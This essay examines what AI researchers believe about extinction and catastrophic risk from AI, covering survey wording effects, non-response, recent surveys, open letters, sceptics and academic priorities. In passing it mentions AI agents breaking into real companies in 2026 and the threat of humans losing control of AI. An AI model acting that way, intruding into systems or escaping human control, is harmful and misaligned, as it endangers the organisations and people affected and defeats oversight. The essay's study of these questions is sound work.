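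In AI Impacts' 2022 survey, conducted before ChatGPT's release, 48% of researchers gave the worst outcome at least a 10% chance. That share was higher than in the later survey, so by this measure concern fell as AI became better known. The later survey drew respondents from four more publication venues, but researchers from the original two gave much the same answers as the others, so the larger sample probably doesn't explain the fall.

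Seventy per cent of respondents to the AI Impacts survey thought society should give safety research a higher priority. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) reported that a strong majority of researchers held the same view in 2019. But AI Impacts defined safety research broadly. Its examples included policy research on AI's public benefits and, in one version of the question, work on reducing bias, so a respondent could want more safety research without fearing a catastrophe.

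### The same danger in different words

Each respondent also answered one of three questions about AI causing human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power. AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, so differences between the answers come from wording or chance.

| What the question asked about | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| An extremely bad long-run outcome (everyone) | 2,704 | 5% | 9.0% |
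| AI advances causing extinction or disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| The same, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control AI causing extinction or disempowerment | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |

Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction, so the probability in the last row cannot logically be higher than the one in the second. Yet the last row's mean is 3.2 points higher and its median is twice as high. With samples of this size, chance alone would produce such a gap in the means less than 1% of the time. Presumably naming a mechanism made the disaster easier to imagine.

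The question's wording also affects the headline. About 51% of those asked about control put the chance at 10% or more, compared with 38% of those asked about an extremely bad outcome, so a journalist could truthfully report "more than half" or "over a third". Grace and colleagues cite a much larger effect in an experiment where college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how the question was asked. The 5% figure shows that the typical researcher would not rule out disaster, but it is a poor measure of how likely disaster is.

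Some researchers objected to the survey's questions. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, machine-learning researcher Thomas Dietterich said that not everyone in the field accepts that such machines will ever exist, and that almost any result could support an alarming conclusion. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam later regretted taking part because the survey asked about extinction without specifying how it would happen.

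### Non-response and the choice of population

Because 85% of the researchers did not reply, the results may overrepresent those who are worried. If researchers who see at least a 10% chance of disaster were twice as likely to answer as the rest, the true share would be 23%, not 38%. If they were three times as likely, it would be 17%.

There is some evidence against a bias that large. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, written by the survey's leader, Katja Grace, reports that 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, so few people quit over the questions about extinction. Respondents who had thought little or very little about smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%. Grace is defending her own work, but this is a good check, because people who have hardly considered a subject are unlikely to answer a survey to promote it.

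The choice of population matters more, since the figure quoted from "AI experts" on extinction can be 5% or 25% depending on who is asked. In a group of forecasters that Epoch AI described as largely junior AI professionals with views common in the AI safety community, three-quarters gave over a 10% chance of extremely bad outcomes, twice the share among conference authors. In February 2026, 59 people attending a summit on existential risk gave a median of 25% for human extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100.

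### Surveys from 2024 to 2026

The largest newer survey asked researchers to name, in their own words, their biggest worry about AI. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analysed replies from 4,260 people who had recently posted AI papers online. Only 3.4% named existential risk, and another 4% named alignment and control. The most common answers were malicious use (10.6%), other misuse (9.9%) and misinformation (8.8%). In a separate question, 87% said AI's benefits outweighed or matched its risks.

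The 3% and the 38% are compatible, because one person can give both answers. A researcher who sees a 10% chance of extinction some decades away, and is sure that criminals will misuse AI next year, might well name criminal misuse. The open question is the better guide to priorities because it forces people to choose, but its categories overlap. For example, someone who fears that terrorists will use AI to engineer a pandemic would probably count under malicious use.

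Grace and her critics also disagree about response rates. O'Donovan and colleagues report 7.6% for their survey, while AI Impacts puts it at 4%. Both figures are defensible, because 7.6% of the 99,516 people invited started the survey and 4.3% gave answers that the team used. Both are well below the 15% response rate of 2023. The survey ran in June and July 2024, so readers who go by its publication date will think it more current than it is.

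Other recent studies suggest more alarm, though none sampled the field as widely. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The academics were more sceptical than the company researchers about explosive growth. The sample is too small to represent the field, and interviewing people about automated research encourages them to call it important.

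The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a panel of AI experts' estimates from May and June 2026. It defines a catastrophe as AI causing the deaths of more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The median expert gave this a 2% chance by 2100 if AI progresses slowly until 2030, and 10% if it progresses rapidly. These figures are not comparable with the 5% from 2023, because the panel is not a sample of conference authors and the threshold for a catastrophe is far below extinction. But they show that experts who disagree only about how fast AI will progress could give risk estimates that differ fivefold.

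The newest survey result is from November 2026. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported that more than half of the AI researchers surveyed favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, 35% of respondents said slower progress would make them most optimistic for humanity's future, and 38% said faster. The questions differed, and most academics don't build frontier models, so a slowdown would affect them little. Opinion has still probably moved towards caution, in a year when AI agents broke into real companies. AI Impacts ran its survey again in 2024, and asking the same questions a fifth time would show how far opinion has moved.

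### Two public statements

People who sign an open letter put their names to an opinion, which exposes them to criticism that survey respondents avoid. The best-known letter on this subject, published by the Center for AI Safety in May 2023, is a single sentence stating that "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), hundreds of AI researchers and industry leaders signed it. They included the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, as well as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who have both won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize.

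Yann LeCun, who shared that prize with them and was then Meta's chief AI scientist, did not sign. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, and Andrew Ng, a Stanford computer scientist who had co-founded Google's main AI research team, did not sign either. LeCun thought it was premature to rank the dangers of superhuman AI before anyone knew how to build a machine even as smart as a dog. Ng expected AI to help prevent extinction from pandemics and other causes. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and other critics of the industry objected that talk of extinction distracted people from the harm AI was already causing and made the companies' products sound more powerful than they were.

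Another weakness is that the sentence included no request for anyone to act. It was also easy to agree with. In a July 2023 poll that used the same wording, 70% of American voters agreed, though only about 40% of Harvard undergraduates did in a 2024 survey.

The Future of Life Institute's statement of October 2025 went further, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and controllably. Hinton, Bengio and Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of the field's standard textbook, signed again, joined by public figures as different as Steve Bannon and Prince Harry. Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei, who had signed the 2023 statement, did not sign this one. LeCun signed neither statement.

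The executives endorsed the 2023 statement, which put no restrictions on their companies, but declined to sign the 2025 one, which called for a ban on superintelligence, which some of them were openly trying to build. Declining doesn't prove that they were insincere in 2023. A ban might be impossible to enforce, and scientists may be unable to agree that superintelligence is safe before anyone has built something close to it. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, also criticised the 2025 statement as too vague to turn into policy. But because the executives declined, outsiders can infer from the 2023 signatures only that they considered extinction possible, not that they would give up their main project to avoid it.

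For academics, the two statements differed less in what signing put at risk, since few academics were building superintelligence. They mainly risked their reputation among colleagues who dislike speculation.

Individual researchers have since gone further. In September 2026, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reported that Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* reported that the nonprofit Palisade Research had filmed current and former company researchers who said their fears were sincere and not marketing. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of extinction at 10% or more, as 38% of researchers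 had done anonymously in 2023. Saying this on camera while working for the company concerned takes more courage than saying it anonymously. But Palisade selects for worried people, so the videos don't show how many of their colleagues agree.

### Researchers who think the risk is overstated

A large share of the field is not very worried. In the 2023 survey, 42% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome less than a 5% chance. On another question, 55% said that people's concerns about future AI risks came largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding AI research.

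O'Donovan and colleagues cite a survey of 475 AAAI members in which 76% thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence, roughly AI as capable as people across the board. This is a technical reason to doubt that machines able to overpower humanity are on the way. The argument has weakened as AI has improved. An academic AI researcher writes in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) that it is now very hard to find concrete tasks that researchers would confidently say will remain beyond AI for long.

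Van Erven's objection that nobody has specified the mechanism has held up better. People worried about catastrophic risk can now point to the break-ins of 2026. A sceptic can answer that these were serious but ordinary security failures, which companies can detect and correct, and that much more would have to go wrong before such an agent threatened everyone.

Other sceptics accept that AI will become very powerful but expect society to keep up. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* that even transformative inventions take decades to spread, which leaves time to adapt. Several forecasters on the 2026 panel similarly expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules before AI could kill a tenth of humanity. Much depends on whether smaller disasters would come first and whether governments would react quickly enough.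 If AI automates its own development, there may be much less time than Narayanan and Kapoor assumed.

Academics are also cautious because of their field's history. According to the same 2026 paper, AI researchers damaged their reputation by promising too much before the "AI winters", periods when interest and funding collapsed, and the field then learned to value rigorous results over predictions. A researcher can therefore decline to speculate about extinction out of professional habit, without having concluded it is unlikely.

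A researcher who has considered these arguments and puts the risk at one in 10,000 can reasonably work on medical imaging instead of AI control, and calling that choice neglect assumes the estimate is wrong. But many researchers on both sides have given the matter little thought. Only 10% of AI Impacts' respondents said the social impact of smarter-than-human machines had been a particular interest of theirs.

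### From opinion to action

The fairest test of whether researchers act on their opinions includes only those who think the risk is substantial. In 2023, 38% of surveyed researchers put the risk at 10% or more, while about 1.5% of papers at the three main machine-learning conferences were about safety. Even if strong non-response bias had inflated the survey result and the true figure was 17%, the share of worried researchers would have been about 11 times the share of safety papers. The share of safety papers has since risen to about 8%, narrowing the gap, but most researchers who saw a serious danger evidently worked on something else.

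In the 2023 survey, after reading a short account of the alignment problem, 54% of respondents called it very important or among the most important problems in the field, and 57% thought it harder than other problems in AI. But they did not generally think it more valuable to work on today. These views are consistent if useful work has to wait for more advanced systems, though that reason weakens as those systems arrive. The question about priorities also concerned what "society" should do, so respondents could call for more safety research and expect others to do it. Researchers can also take a danger seriously without all working on it, just as most doctors who fear a pandemic go on treating other diseases.

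Some of the inaction is harder to defend. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* describes researchers who expect AI to soon surpass people at every cognitive task but "otherwise seem to live their lives as before".

Academics also control whom their departments hire, what they teach and which doctoral students they accept. There are examples of safety work in each of these areas, but no one has yet shown that it happens on a large scale. Harvard offered a graduate course on AI safety in autumn 2025, taught by Boaz Barak, a professor who also worked at OpenAI. The Future of Life Institute pays for doctoral fellowships on existential safety. King's College London and Imperial College London run a publicly funded doctoral centre in "safe and trusted" AI, although much of its work is on making software verifiable and explainable, not on catastrophic risk. None of the surveys and paper counts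 described here includes figures for faculty posts, courses or doctoral places in safety, so they can't show whether departments' actions match their members' stated concern.

A permanent faculty post would be the strongest sign of the three. A department fills only a few each year, and the person it appoints may stay for 30 years and train a dozen or more doctoral students. An elective course can disappear when its teacher leaves. But these posts would be difficult to count, because departments often advertise for machine learning in general and the new professor chooses the topic. Researchers would have to classify professors by their publications, which would lead to the same disputes over definitions as the counts of papers.

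Universities also change slowly. A student who began a doctorate in 2023, when safety was still a rare topic, may not be ready for a faculty job until the end of the decade, so a shortage of safety professors in 2026 would be weak evidence that departments don't care. The number of doctoral places should change sooner, and short research fellowships can grow faster still, partly because nonprofits run many of them and each lasts only months.

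Surveys could measure priorities more accurately by asking people what they would give up. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, a forum proposal from May 2026, suggests starting with a survey and working towards a conditional pledge by researchers at seven leading AI companies to walk out together. An easier question for academics is whether they would give their next doctoral place to a safety student if it meant turning away someone in their own specialty.
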